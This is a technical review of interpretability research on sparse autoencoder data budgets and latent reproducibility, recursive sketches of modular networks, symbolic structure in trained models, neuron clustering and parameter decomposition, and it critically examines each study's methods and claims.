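In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data. They trained four sparse autoencoder designs (ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) on activations from Pythia-160M, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B. The full runs used 500 million tokens, and the smaller runs used a random 1%, 5% or 10% of the activations (5, 25 or 50 million tokens).

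Reconstruction was good even with the fewest tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B with 16,384 latents and 80 active, loss recovered was 97.9% with 5 million tokens, 98.5% with 50 million and 98.7% with 500 million. The 5-million-token run left about 60% more loss unrecovered than the 500-million-token run, a difference that looks small when expressed as loss recovered. The 50-million-token run came much closer to the longest run.

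Most other SAEBench scores did not improve steadily with more data. Sparse probing scores changed little, and description scores rose in some configurations and fell in others. Absorption in the ReLU SAEs on Gemma-2-2B worsened by about 10 percentage points between 5 million and 500 million tokens.

The choice of activations also mattered. Ghosh and colleagues tried selecting activations that were as far apart as possible instead of at random. The selected vectors were longer than usual, by 29% on average in the smallest Gemma-2-2B run. SAEs trained on them reconstructed activations less accurately but had better description scores in 79% of comparisons. Selecting activations this way could help with some rare features, but it also changes which activations the dictionary fits best.

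Ghosh and colleagues then checked whether the smaller runs had learned the same latents as the full run. They paired the latents of each smaller run one to one with those of the full run to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder rows and once using the atoms. A latent counts as strictly matched if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosine similarities are above 0.7. They report results for two of the designs.

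| Model | Design | 5M tokens | 25M tokens | 50M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |

The share of latents with the same partner in both pairings was much higher, at 67% for BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B with only 5 million tokens. But these latents can still differ in meaning from their partners. In one pair with moderate similarity, the latent from the small run responded to medical topics and its partner to mathematical expressions and code.

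Ghosh and colleagues conclude that SAEs need much more data to learn reproducible latents than to reconstruct well. Three details of the experiment affect how far this conclusion holds.

SAEs match more easily if their training runs started from the same random weights. For instance, a latent that died early in both runs would keep its starting direction and count as a perfect match. Ghosh and colleagues don't report whether the runs shared starting weights, but their examples suggest that at least some did. In two of the three pairs of ReLU latents they describe, both latents have the same index number. Index numbers are arbitrary, so with different starting weights this would happen by chance less than once in ten million times. SAEs with different starting weights would probably match less often than in the table.

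It is also unclear whether the smaller runs had fewer training updates. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of updates fixed and that they used each activation once, in batches of 2,048, which can't both be true. Using each activation once would mean about 2,400 updates for 5 million tokens and 244,000 for 500 million. The training schedule raises the sparsity penalty gradually over 5,000 updates, so a run with 2,400 would have stopped at about half the full penalty. In the full ReLU runs on Gemma-2-2B, halving the strongest penalty roughly tripled the number of active latents. Yet the smallest run ended with 83 active latents per token, almost the same as the full run's 84, so it may have had more than 2,400 updates or a shortened schedule. If the smaller runs did have fewer updates, longer training could explain the rising match rates just as well as more data could.

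The study also lacks a second full run to show how many latents could match. SAEs trained on identical data from different starting weights differ considerably, so 100% is not a realistic target. The Gemma-2-2B BatchTopK run with 50 million tokens had reached the ceiling if two full runs would match on only 30% of their latents, but was well below it if they would match on 90%.

None of this undermines the finding that SAEs with almost the same scores can have different latents. A shared start would, if anything, make it more striking. Ghosh and colleagues' practical advice also stands. They say that a small budget can be enough for reconstruction, but that anyone who wants to treat a single latent as a discovery should check that it reappears. The claim that reproducibility requires more data is less secure.

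A shortage of examples also probably doesn't explain most of the missing matches. Even in the widest and sparsest BatchTopK SAEs in the study, with 65,536 latents and 80 active, the average latent fires about 6,100 times in 5 million tokens. Many latents fire less often than that, and the rarest may well have too few examples. But on Gemma-2-2B, 98% of the BatchTopK latents had no strict match at that token budget. Too few updates, or a training objective that many different dictionaries satisfy almost equally well, would explain this better.

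## Can sketches reveal which modules a network used?

*Recursive Sketches for Modular Deep Learning* (Ghazi, Panigrahy and Wang, 2019) describes sketches that record which of a network's modules were active in one run and roughly what they produced. Each sketch is a single vector computed with random matrices, and anyone who has the matrices can decode it. Given enough sketches, dictionary learning can also recover the matrices. They were designed to be recoverable, which makes this much easier. But someone has to specify the modules beforehand, so the method can't discover them in an ordinary trained network.

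### Sketching one layer of modules

Suppose an image network has separate modules for cats, dogs, chairs and other objects. When a module detects an object, it outputs a vector of numbers describing it, such as a cat's size and colour. Ghazi and colleagues scale each output vector to length one and pad it with zeros until it is as long as the sketch. Each detection also has a weight that reflects its importance to the final output, and the weights sum to one.

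In the simplest version, each module has its own random rotation R, a matrix that turns vectors without changing their length. For a photo with a cat and a dog of equal weight, the sketch is

s = 0.5·R_cat·x_cat + 0.5·R_dog·x_dog.

To read the cat's vector, we multiply s by the transpose of R_cat, which undoes that rotation:

R_catᵀ·s = 0.5·x_cat + 0.5·R_catᵀ·R_dog·x_dog.

The first term is the cat's vector multiplied by 1/2. The second is the dog's vector after a random rotation, which spreads it over all the coordinates. In d dimensions, each coordinate of a randomly rotated unit vector typically has magnitude about 1/√d.

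Suppose the sketch has 10,000 dimensions and the cat's vector is (0.6, 0, 0.8), followed by zeros. The dog then changes each coordinate by about 0.005. Doubling the result to undo the cat's weight gives the cat's vector with a typical error of 0.01 per coordinate. If the cat's weight is only 0.05 and the dog's is 0.95, we have to multiply by 20, which gives a typical error of about 0.2. The 0.6 and 0.8 would still stand out, but a true value of 0.2 would not. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take about 3.6 million dimensions. The error is this large partly because the dog holds all the remaining weight. If 19 other modules shared that weight equally, their interference would partly cancel and the error would be about 0.04.

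The same calculation shows whether a module was active. In the photo with equal weights, the cat matrix gives readings near 0.3 and 0.4 in the cat's two nonzero coordinates. The matrix of a bird module that detected nothing gives only random values of about 0.007.

Ghazi and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the largest error in any coordinate is at most of order log N/(w√d), where w is the detection's weight and N grows with the number of modules and detections.

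A sketch can be far shorter than the full list of module outputs. In *Provable Hierarchical Lifelong Learning with a Sketch-based Modular Architecture*, Deng, Fryer and colleagues (2021) state that k·p·log N dimensions are sufficient if at most k of N modules are active and each outputs p numbers. This resembles the compressed sensing formula, with an extra factor of p for the length of the outputs. If 50 of a million modules are active and each module outputs 100 numbers, the sketch needs about 69,000 dimensions (ignoring constants), while the full list has 100 million numbers.

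A plain list of the 50 active modules and their outputs would take only 5,050 numbers. Ghazi and colleagues considered storing such structured records, but they argue that sketches give finer control over the trade-off between accuracy and space, and that they suit machine learning because they are ordinary vectors. For example, one can compare two scenes by taking the inner product of their sketches, which is close to zero if the scenes share no modules. Deleting the end of a sketch saves space and makes every reading somewhat noisier, but doesn't erase any particular object.

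### Repeated modules and deeper networks

If a photo contains two cats, both outputs go through the same matrix, and decoding returns the sum of their vectors. Ghazi and colleagues make two changes to handle this.

To count each module's detections, every detection gets a tag, the fixed vector e = (1, 0, 0, …), and each module gets a second random matrix to encode the tag. Decoding with this matrix adds up the module's tags, so the first coordinate counts its detections. For two cats and a dog with equal weights in 10,000 dimensions, the cat module's rescaled reading is 2 with a typical error of about 0.03, so rounding gives the exact count.

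They also multiply the i-th detection in the sum by (I + Rᵢ)/2, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and Rᵢ is a random matrix for position i. The I half lets a reader query all the cats together, as before, so she can count them in one step. The Rᵢ half stores a second copy of each detection, which she can recover only by applying the transpose of Rᵢ, and this lets her tell the second cat from the first.

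In a deeper network, modules use each other's outputs. A face module might use the outputs of an eye module, for instance. The communication graph lists which detections fed into which others on a given input, with a weight for each connection. Ghazi and colleagues compute a sketch for every detection, starting at the bottom. If a module has output x and its inputs have sketches s₁, s₂, … with weights w₁, w₂, …, the calculation has three steps:

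1. Its own part is a = ½·A·x + ½·T·e, where A is the module's matrix for outputs and T is its matrix for tags.
2. The part for its inputs is b = w₁·½(I + R₁)·s₁ + w₂·½(I + R₂)·s₂ + …
3. Its sketch is s = ½(I + C)·(¼(I + P)·a + ¼(I + Q)·b), where P and Q keep the two parts separable and C is a third matrix belonging to the module.

The sketch of the whole run is the part b for the network's final output. Because each sketch contains the sketches of its inputs, a reader can unpack it level by level. For example, the reader can count all the eyes in the scene by decoding with the eye module's T. To count only the eyes that the face module used, the reader first applies the transpose of the face module's matrix C.

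Deeper detections are harder to recover because information from each level passes through three matrices of the form ½(I + R), and a reader can use only half of what each lets through. The proven error bound for a detection at depth h is of order 8^h·h·δ/w, where δ is about 1/√d, ignoring logarithms. Keeping the same bound with one more level therefore requires at least 64 times as many dimensions. Effective weights also shrink with depth. If an edge is responsible for 10% of a cat, and the cat for 50% of the output, the edge's effective weight along that path is 5%.

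### Recovering the matrices from the sketches

Someone who has the sketches but not the random matrices faces a dictionary learning problem. At each level, a sketch is roughly R₁x₁ + R₂x₂ + …, so the columns of the matrices are the atoms and the entries of the unknown vectors x₁, x₂, … are the code. With 100 matrices in 10,000 dimensions, the dictionary would have a million atoms.

An ordinary dictionary learning method would not be good enough here, because it leaves the order and signs of the atoms undetermined. The recovered vectors x₁, x₂, … are themselves sketches that need decoding in the next round, and this fails if their coordinates are in the wrong order. Ghazi and colleagues therefore don't use random rotations for this part. They build each column out of blocks, most of which can be zero. In a nonzero block, every entry has the same absolute value, and the signs spell out three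 things:

- a random string that identifies the column
- the column's number in binary, plus two bits for working out the correct signs
- a signature shared by all columns of the same matrix.

The algorithm looks for blocks of a sketch in which a single column dominates. Suppose a column contributes a block of three entries with signs (+, −, +) and strength 0.8. Alone, the block is (0.8, −0.8, 0.8), and the equal sizes show that it has only one source. If a second column adds (0.5, 0.5, −0.5), the block becomes (1.3, −0.3, 0.3), and the algorithm skips it. A much weaker second column would change the values only slightly, for example to (0.81, −0.79, 0.79), and rounding would recover the original signs. The zero blocks matter because they leave places where one column appears without interference from other strong ones.

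The algorithm accepts a pattern only if its random string also appears in enough other blocks of the same sketch. It then groups patterns by their matrix signature, reads off the column number and sign, and estimates the coefficient from the size of the entries.

Ghazi and colleagues assume only that each code's Euclidean length is bounded. A vector of length one can have at most 100 entries of size 0.1 or more, so it is sparse at that accuracy. Theorems for ordinary dictionary learning usually make stronger assumptions about the codes, but they don't assume that anyone can write labels into the atoms.

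Theorem 4 in the paper gives a recovery guarantee for N matrices and a fixed number H of levels. The algorithm receives S·N^(h−1) samples at level h, where S is the basic number of samples. Each sample can have an error of at most ε_h per coordinate, plus other noise whose absolute values sum to at most order √d. If the blocks and the sketch are large enough, the algorithm recovers every coefficient to within ε_(h+1) with high probability, in time polynomial in the number of samples and dimensions. It also recovers each atom that has a coefficient of at least ε_(h+1) in some sample, with at most 20% of the atom's entries wrong. It may not recover atoms whose coefficients are always smaller.

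Decoding splits every vector into N new ones, many of them empty, and these are the samples for the next level. The factor N^(h−1) therefore doesn't require the analyst to collect more sketches for deeper levels, but the number of vectors still grows quickly. In the proof, H is three times the depth of the network, and N is three times the number of modules or detections, whichever is larger. A network of depth two with 100 modules and 10,000 sketches would produce about 80 trillion vectors by the fifth level, unless the analyst discarded the empty ones along the way.

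The required accuracy is an even bigger obstacle. The proof requires ε_h to be a power of ε_(h+1), with a sufficiently large exponent. Even if the exponent were only 2, a final error of 0.1 in this network would require an error of 10⁻¹⁶ in the first round of decoding. The proof's formulas would then require a sketch with more than 10⁶⁰ dimensions. A better analysis could reduce this enormously, but the current theorem establishes that recovery is possible in principle, with resource requirements that are polynomial for a fixed depth.

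### Learning the modules themselves

An analyst can unpack a collection of sketches down to the outputs of individual modules by decoding repeatedly. She also has to tell whether each recovered vector is an output, a tag or a sketch that needs more decoding. The tags help because each has one large coordinate at the start, whereas a sketch is spread over many coordinates. The tag recovered with an output also shows how much the weights have shrunk that output, so she can restore its scale.

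The result is a list of inputs and outputs for each module, and she can train a copy of the module on this list. Theorem 5 states that this works, with high probability, if

- the network's depth is constant
- the module is learnable from polynomially many input-output pairs with errors of up to ε in each coordinate
- the module is active, and all its inputs have an effective weight of at least w, in at least a 1/poly(N) fraction of cases.

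The analyst needs polynomially many sketches of dimension poly(1/w, 1/ε)·log² N. If the modules are connected in the same tree on every input, she can also recover the connections that have enough weight on enough of the inputs. If the connections vary from input to input, she can still learn the modules, but not the rule that determines which of them are connected.

The theorem assumes that each module can be learned by itself, and for many functions nobody knows how to guarantee this. The sketches help by breaking the problem of learning a deep network from its inputs and outputs into separate problems, one per module.

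### What the guarantees don't cover

Computing a sketch requires knowing what the modules are, which of them fed into which others, and how much each contributed. Ghazi and colleagues assume all of this is known. Anyone who can compute a sketch could therefore save the same information directly. Sketches are useful when there is too much to save, or when someone later wants to ask questions that nobody anticipated, such as how often a room contained a cat over the past year.

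The guarantees also depend on matrices that the designers chose. The recovery algorithm relies on column numbers and matrix signatures that training doesn't put into a network's weights, so it would fail on ordinary activations even if they contained a sum of module outputs.

Panigrahy (2019) also explains the idea in *How does the Mind store Information?*, where he calls modularity a major assumption and writes that "the networks learned today are far from having a modular interpretation". He suggests looking for places where little information flows between parts of a network, or treating each layer as a module. Ghazi and Wang (2019), in a blog post also titled *Recursive Sketches for Modular Deep Learning*, propose treating a convolutional network's kernels, the small filters it applies across an image, as modules.

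Treating layers as modules is simple but not very informative, because every layer of a standard transformer runs on every token. The error bound for the recursive sketch would also be useless. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and 8¹² is about 69 billion, so the sketch would need more than 10²¹ dimensions before the bound guaranteed anything. Sketching all 12 layers side by side would avoid this problem and lose little, since the order of the layers never changes.

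Kernels or neurons would be more informative modules, because different ones respond to different inputs. But if each module is a single neuron, a sketch is only a compressed list of neuron activations, and the analyst still has to interpret each neuron.

The original paper is purely theoretical. It lists interpretability as a possible application, and Ghazi and Wang describe the connection as a direction for future work. Nobody appears to have published a test of recursive sketches on an ordinary trained network.

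### Building modules during training

Deng and colleagues address the assumption that the modules are given. They point out that no algorithm was known for building such a hierarchy of modules from training data, and propose an architecture for lifelong learning, in which a system receives many tasks over time and reuses earlier solutions.

The system represents every input and every module output as a sketch. A locality-sensitive hash function assigns each sketch to a bucket in a large table, and similar sketches tend to land in the same bucket. A bucket can hold a small neural network, which acts as a module. When sketches of a new kind keep arriving at an empty bucket, the system starts training a module there. The sketches of a module's outputs go back to the table and may activate other modules.

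The main results concern tasks that build on each other. Suppose there are N tasks, each depends on at most r others, and the longest chain of dependencies has length ℓ. Each example comes with a label for its task. The system first trains modules without input from other modules and freezes those that become accurate enough. For each remaining task, it then tries every combination of up to r frozen modules as extra inputs, and it repeats this at higher levels. If M examples are enough to learn any one step, the system can learn all the tasks within about ℓ·M·N·ln(1/δ) examples, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. Trying the combinations multiplies the computation by up to about N^r. For example, 100 tasks with r = 2 give 4,950 pairs of modules to consider. The permitted error also grows by a constant factor at each level.

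A second theorem covers the case without explicit task labels, where the system must infer the task from the outputs of earlier modules. The bound on the number of examples then grows by a factor of 2 raised to a power of order r² + r·log(N/r).

Deng and colleagues compared a modular system with a single network in two experiments. In the first, the task was to combine K yes-or-no answers, each determined by which side of a plane a point lay on. The single network, trained from start to finish, failed once K reached 7, even though it had ten times as many hidden units as each module. The modular system still did well at K = 10. In the second, the task was to read five handwritten digits in one image. The modular system reached 92.0% accuracy and the single network 74.5%.

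The modular system had an important advantage in both experiments because it also trained on the intermediate tasks, with correct answers for each of the K questions, or for single digits and their positions in the image. The single network had to learn these steps from the final answers. The experiments therefore support teaching a network in stages, but they provide little evidence about sketches because both used a simplified algorithm that passes module outputs directly to other modules, without sketches or a hash table.

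In *Sketch based Memory for Neural Networks*, Panigrahy, Wang and Zaheer (2021) add a sketch-based memory to a neural network. Each layer supplements its output with information from this memory before passing it on. As in the lifelong-learning system, the designers build the sketches into the network.

### Do trained networks form sketches of their own?

Training could conceivably lead a network to store information in a similar way without anyone designing it to. Researchers have looked for this with vector symbolic architectures, an older family of methods that store structured information in vectors using two operations. Bundling adds vectors, so the sum resembles each of them. Binding combines two vectors, such as those for a word and its grammatical role, in a way that can be reversed. *Hyperdimensional Probe* (2025) decodes language models with a version in which every concept has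 a random vector and binding multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Multiplying the result by one of them recovers the other.

A sketch similarly binds each output to its module with a matrix and bundles the results by adding them. Ghazi and colleagues note the similarity, but their output vectors come from a trained network and may be correlated, so they have to randomise the vectors before adding them.

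The residual stream of a transformer is also a sum, and each MLP block adds a term of the same form as those in the simplest sketch. *Attention as Binding* (2025) interprets transformers this way but stresses that the match is only approximate, because learned directions aren't perfectly orthogonal and attention heads often serve several functions at once. The error bounds for sketches assume independent random matrices, so they don't apply to transformers.

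In *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2024) looked for such operations in the weights of GPT-2 small. They found that the attention matrices consist of nearly orthogonal vectors, as binding requires. This is weak evidence, since a matrix of random numbers would look similar. They also tried to match each neuron's input weights with a plain sum of word vectors. In the first layer, more than 80% of neurons had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5. For example, one neuron's weights resembled a sum of the vectors for first names. In the middle layers, only 30–50% of neurons reached 0.3, even though the sums could also include the output vectors of earlier components.

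These similarities are hard to interpret because the method can choose from so many vectors. GPT-2 small has about 50,000 word vectors in 768 dimensions. If they were all random, the sum of the 40 vectors that best match a random direction would have a similarity of about 0.6 to that direction. Knittel and colleagues restricted their choice of vectors in several ways, so the chance level for their method could be much lower. The similarities still need to be compared with results from random weights before they can count as strong evidence. An intervention on one neuron gives more direct evidence. The neuron appeared from its weights to promote the word "to" after certain words, and switching it off made "to" less likely after "In relation" but not after "I was listening".

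The best evidence comes from McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They start from a problem with simple sums of features: if a sentence's vector is the sum of its words' vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" are identical. A tensor product representation avoids this by giving each word a vector f and each role, such as subject or object, a vector r. It combines them into a table f⊗r, which contains every product of an entry of f with an entry of r, and adds up the tables. McCoy and colleagues allow a further matrix W and constant b, so the full representation is

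W(f₁⊗r₁ + f₂⊗r₂ + …) + b.

The simplest sketch is a special case of this formula, with module outputs in place of words and modules in place of roles.

When McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula to the activations of trained networks and replaced the real activations with the fitted ones, the networks' behaviour changed little or not at all. They found this structure in small networks trained to manipulate lists and in seven large language models, one of which, GPT-OSS-20b, they studied in detail on arithmetic, logic, code and language. Editing the representation also had the expected effects. After they edited the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" from the subject to the object, the network behaved as if the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

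They also fitted the formula to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and it still worked when "scientist" was the subject. This would be hard to explain if the network had an unrelated direction for each word-role pair. A learned dictionary that can only add atoms would need 100,000 of them to cover 10,000 words in 10 roles, whereas the formula needs 10,010 vectors and a matrix.

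McCoy and colleagues had to propose the words and roles themselves, so their method tests a hypothesis about the structure but doesn't discover the structure on its own. Their roles are also positions in the input, such as "subject", whereas the roles in a sketch would be modules. The fitted formula can show that an activation vector stores "clever" as a description of the doctor, but not which parts of the network computed this.

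## Can modules be found in an ordinary trained network?

A recursive sketch can only record modules that someone has already specified. To find modules in a network that was not built from them, researchers have tried clustering its neurons, grouping the latents of a sparse autoencoder, and splitting up the weights. A clustering algorithm returns groups even for a random network, so the groups are only interesting if they beat a random baseline. To count as modules, they must each do one identifiable job.

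### Clustering neurons by their connections

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated image classifiers as graphs. Each neuron is a node, and the strength of a link is the absolute value of the weight between two neurons. For each group of neurons, they divided the total strength of the links leaving the group by the total strength of all links attached to its neurons. The sum of these ratios is the normalised cut, and a low value means the groups are well separated.

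Finding the partition with the lowest normalised cut is NP-hard, so they used an approximation called spectral clustering. It computes a few eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph, which give each neuron a short list of coordinates. Strongly linked neurons tend to get similar coordinates. K-means then groups the neurons by their coordinates.

Uneven weights alone can produce some clustering. To control for this, Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement. The table shows their results for 12 groups, converted to the average share of a group's link strength that leads outside the group.

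| Network | Trained | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 83.5% | 84.7% |
| Digit classifier, pruned | 74.0% | 76.5% |
| Digit classifier, pruned, with dropout | 69.6% | 77.1% |
| Random labels, not learned, pruned | 77.8% | 77.7% |
| Random labels, memorised, pruned | 72.9% | 76.3% |
| VGG-16 (photographs) | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| ResNet-50 (photographs) | 34.4% | 34.9% |

Pruning removed 90% of the weights, and dropout switches off random neurons during training. All the digit classifiers in the table were more clusterable than every one of their 50 shuffles, and the photograph classifiers were more clusterable than at least 99 of their 100. The differences are reliable but small. Even in the digit classifiers with the clearest clusters, about 70% of a typical group's link strength leads to other groups. But most of the small convolutional networks were not more clusterable than their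 shuffles, and networks trained with an L1 penalty on their weights were usually far less clusterable than theirs.

The two rows with random labels come from networks trained on images of pure noise. When the network could memorise the images, it became about as clusterable as a digit classifier, but when there were too many to memorise, training produced no more clustering than shuffling did. Filan and colleagues conclude that clusters are a by-product of learning. But memorising noise has no obvious sub-tasks, so the clusters in the digit classifiers need not correspond to sub-tasks either.

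Results are more encouraging for a task that splits naturally into parts. Filan and colleagues trained networks on pictures containing two digits side by side. When the answer was the last digit of their sum, a network could usefully process each half separately, and the pruned networks did better than their shuffled versions by six percentage points. When both halves always showed the same digit, the margin was one point. With pictures of clothing instead of digits, the two margins were nearly equal.

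The result also depends on the number of groups. With 4, 7 or 10 groups, at least 37 of 40 pruned networks were more clusterable than all 320 of their shuffled versions, but with two groups none were. Clusterability therefore isn't specific to 12 groups, but the test doesn't indicate that a network has 12 modules rather than 7.

### Does a cluster do a job?

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested what the clusters do. They clustered neurons either by their weights or by how strongly their activations correlate, then split each cluster by layer. They compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer on importance (how much worse the network performs without the group) and coherence (how much the group's neurons respond to the same features of the input).

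More groups were unusually important than chance would predict, but the average group was not always more important than a random one. A minority of groups may therefore account for the result. The groups were reliably more coherent than random ones, except when the feature was the class label, the feature most obviously related to the task. The results held up in a subset of experiments with 8 or 12 clusters instead of 16. Hod and colleagues describe both measures as proxies and suggest using them to choose which groups to examine more closely.

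In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) linked neurons that affect the same predictions in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They ran 10 million prompts through the model and used gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the top next-token prediction. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer and linked any two that appeared together much more often than their individual frequencies would predict. They then used a standard algorithm to divide the resulting graph into communities and kept those with up to 128 neurons.

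They tested each community on new prompts by setting neurons to zero. Removing the community had to change the model's predictions substantially, and so did removing nearly all the neurons in the layers under test. Keeping the community and removing the others in those layers had to leave the predictions nearly intact. (A few neurons that rank among the most important on more than 20% of prompts stayed on throughout.)

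One community of six neurons in six layers makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". On prompts ending in "an", removing these six changed the probability of the top prediction by 0.42 on average. Removing the other 86,000 or so neurons in those layers, while keeping the six and four of the neurons that always stay on, changed it by only 0.08. The six are largely interchangeable, since removing any one had almost no effect. Other communities, such as one that copies names from earlier in the text, depend on a single member.

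At least one community passed all three tests on 10.3% of new prompts. However, a community can pass in a single layer, where it may have only one neuron, so any other group containing that neuron could also pass. As a baseline, Shilov and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which they swapped neurons at random between communities, keeping each community's size and layers the same. The shuffled communities passed on 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones. So the grouping matters, but a 10% pass rate does not mean that 10% of prompts reveal a true module. When a single community had to pass in at least four layers at once, the pass rate was 8.7%.

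Here too, no single number of groups is right. The algorithm has a resolution setting that determines how finely it divides the graph. The best single setting covered 5.7% of prompts, and combining six settings gave the 10.3%. Adding eight more settings contributed only 0.1 percentage points, so the total is fairly stable even though each setting finds different groups. A language model labeled 42% of the communities as completing common phrases, 20% as adjusting the probability of particular words, and under 4% as retrieving facts or computing something.

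### Grouping latents that fire together

The same procedure can be applied to the latents of a sparse autoencoder, which may be easier to interpret than neurons. Suppose one latent fires on French articles and another on accented letters, and each is active in 10% of texts. If they were independent, both would be active in 1% of texts. If both are active in 8%, a clustering algorithm will group them. But French text activates both, so neither has to influence the other.

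*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) examines this problem for attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Heads may fire together because they share an input but contribute little to the output. They may also add similar signals that the rest of the network cancels out, in which case removing them could even help. The paper therefore uses co-activation only to propose groups. It accepts a group if removing it does the predicted kind of damage, and does significantly more of that damage than removing random heads. Some groups passed this test in the standard models it studied, which use all their weights on every token.

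Grouping latents by co-activation can also miss ones that belong together. If a dictionary splits the circle of weekdays into separate latents for each day and uses one at a time, those latents never fire together. Neither do a "pig" latent and a "mammal" latent that has stopped firing on pigs. An alternative is to link latents that affect each other. Shilov and colleagues credit Marks and colleagues with an automated version of this approach that found thousands of circuits of latents and the behaviours associated with them.

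Direct tests of whether a group of latents does one job are less common. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) describes an SAE trained on a transformer that models recordings of brain activity. Some of its latents respond when the animal sees a grating at 0 degrees. Removing this group made a decoder much worse at recognising that orientation but barely affected its recognition of others. This shows that the group carries information specific to that orientation, but the experimenters had picked these latents for their response to 0 degrees, and the decoder's accuracy doesn't show how the transformer itself uses them.

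### Cutting up the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for modules in the weights. It writes the network's weights as a sum of parameter components, which have to meet three demands:

- They add up to the original weights.
- Only a few are needed to reproduce the network's output on any one input.
- Each is simple, which in practice means that it involves few layers and has low rank.

The three-feature example shows why all three requirements are necessary. Suppose a layer receives the strengths of French, dog and date as three numbers and multiplies them by a matrix W with rows (1, −0.5, −0.5) and (0, 0.87, −0.87). The columns of W are the three feature directions. We can split W into three matrices that each keep one column and replace the others with zeros. They sum to W, each has rank one, and the layer needs only the dog matrix for a text that only mentions a dog. Splitting W by rows,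 one for each neuron, also gives rank-one pieces that sum to W, but the layer needs both pieces for the same text. If we leave W whole, the layer needs just one component for every input, but this component has rank two and we learn nothing new from it.

Splitting by columns produces three components from a rank-two matrix. Parameter decomposition is designed to allow this, because a network in superposition may have more mechanisms than dimensions.

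*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the original method, attribution-based parameter decomposition. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters, then runs the network with only the top k components. Training makes this reduced network match the original and penalises high-rank components. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes three weaknesses of the method. Every component is as large as the whole network, so a thousand components take a thousand times the memory. The analyst must guess k in advance. Gradients are also often a poor guide to the effect of removing a component.

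### Random ablation

Stochastic parameter decomposition, their replacement, splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents. Each one reads a single direction from its input and writes a single direction to its output. A small network estimates the importance g of each subcomponent on each input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (essential). The method then multiplies the subcomponent by

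g + (1 − g)·r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. An essential subcomponent always stays fully on, while one with g = 0 can end up anywhere between off and fully on. Training makes the randomly weakened network match the original and pushes the importance values down, so a subcomponent keeps a high value only if the output suffers without it.

Switching off all the unimportant subcomponents together would be a weaker test. If one subcomponent adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, although the network is using both. Random weakening exposes this because it rarely affects the two equally. It also prevents the method from memorising the data by creating a separate subcomponent for every input. This solution would pass the test if all the other subcomponents were off, but it fails when many of them are partly on.

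### Toy networks with known mechanisms

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on small networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew. One, from Elhage and colleagues, stores five features in two dimensions. Given 20 subcomponents, the method used five, one for each feature, and left the others near zero. The directions of these five matched the true ones almost perfectly (a cosine similarity of 1.000), and their lengths were within 1%. Directions matched equally well in a network with 40 features in 10 dimensions. The older method's components were about 10% too short.

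A harder version of the experiment added a matrix in the middle of the network, which left its input unchanged. A transcoder could split this step into ever more specialised latents, because more latents allow a sparser description. Stochastic decomposition used two subcomponents, the minimum possible, for the two-dimensional version, whereas the attribution-based method failed.

The third test used the network that seems to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. The method split the neurons' incoming weights into 100 subcomponents, one per function, but treated the outgoing weights as one component of rank 50. The attribution-based method had split the outgoing weights into 100 components too. Bushnaq and colleagues think their answer is right and the earlier one resulted from a bad choice of k. But they hadn't been sure of the correct answer in advance, and later work found an unintended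 linear part in this task. This test is therefore weaker evidence than the tests on the networks with five and 40 features.

The answer also depends on how strongly training pushes importance down. With too little pressure, a single function used many subcomponents, and with too much, the outgoing weights split into roughly one piece per function, much as they had under the older method. In this case, the wrong setting also gave a poor reconstruction, which would warn an analyst of the problem.

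### Decomposing a language model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied the approach to a whole language model, except for the matrices that convert between tokens and vectors. The model is tiny by current standards, with four layers and 67 million parameters. They made two main changes to the method. In addition to random ablation, they used an adversary that searches for the values of r that do the most damage. They also added an extra penalty on subcomponents that are often important, which encourages the method to separate unrelated jobs that happen to fit into one rank-one matrix.

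The decomposition started with 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use. On average, 205 were important for any one token. This is a large reduction from the combined rank of the model's 24 weight matrices, which is up to 18,432. The next table shows how well the model predicts text with different subcomponents switched on. The last column gives the share of the original training computation that would produce an equally good model.

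| Subcomponents switched on | Loss | Training computation recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, with the rest weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The rise in loss from 2.72 to 2.94 means that the supposedly unimportant subcomponents are somewhat useful together. More seriously, after the adversary had spent 20 steps searching for damaging combinations of unimportant subcomponents, the model's predictions had a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original ones (identical predictions would score zero). After 160 steps, the divergence was 25, and the output was ruined.

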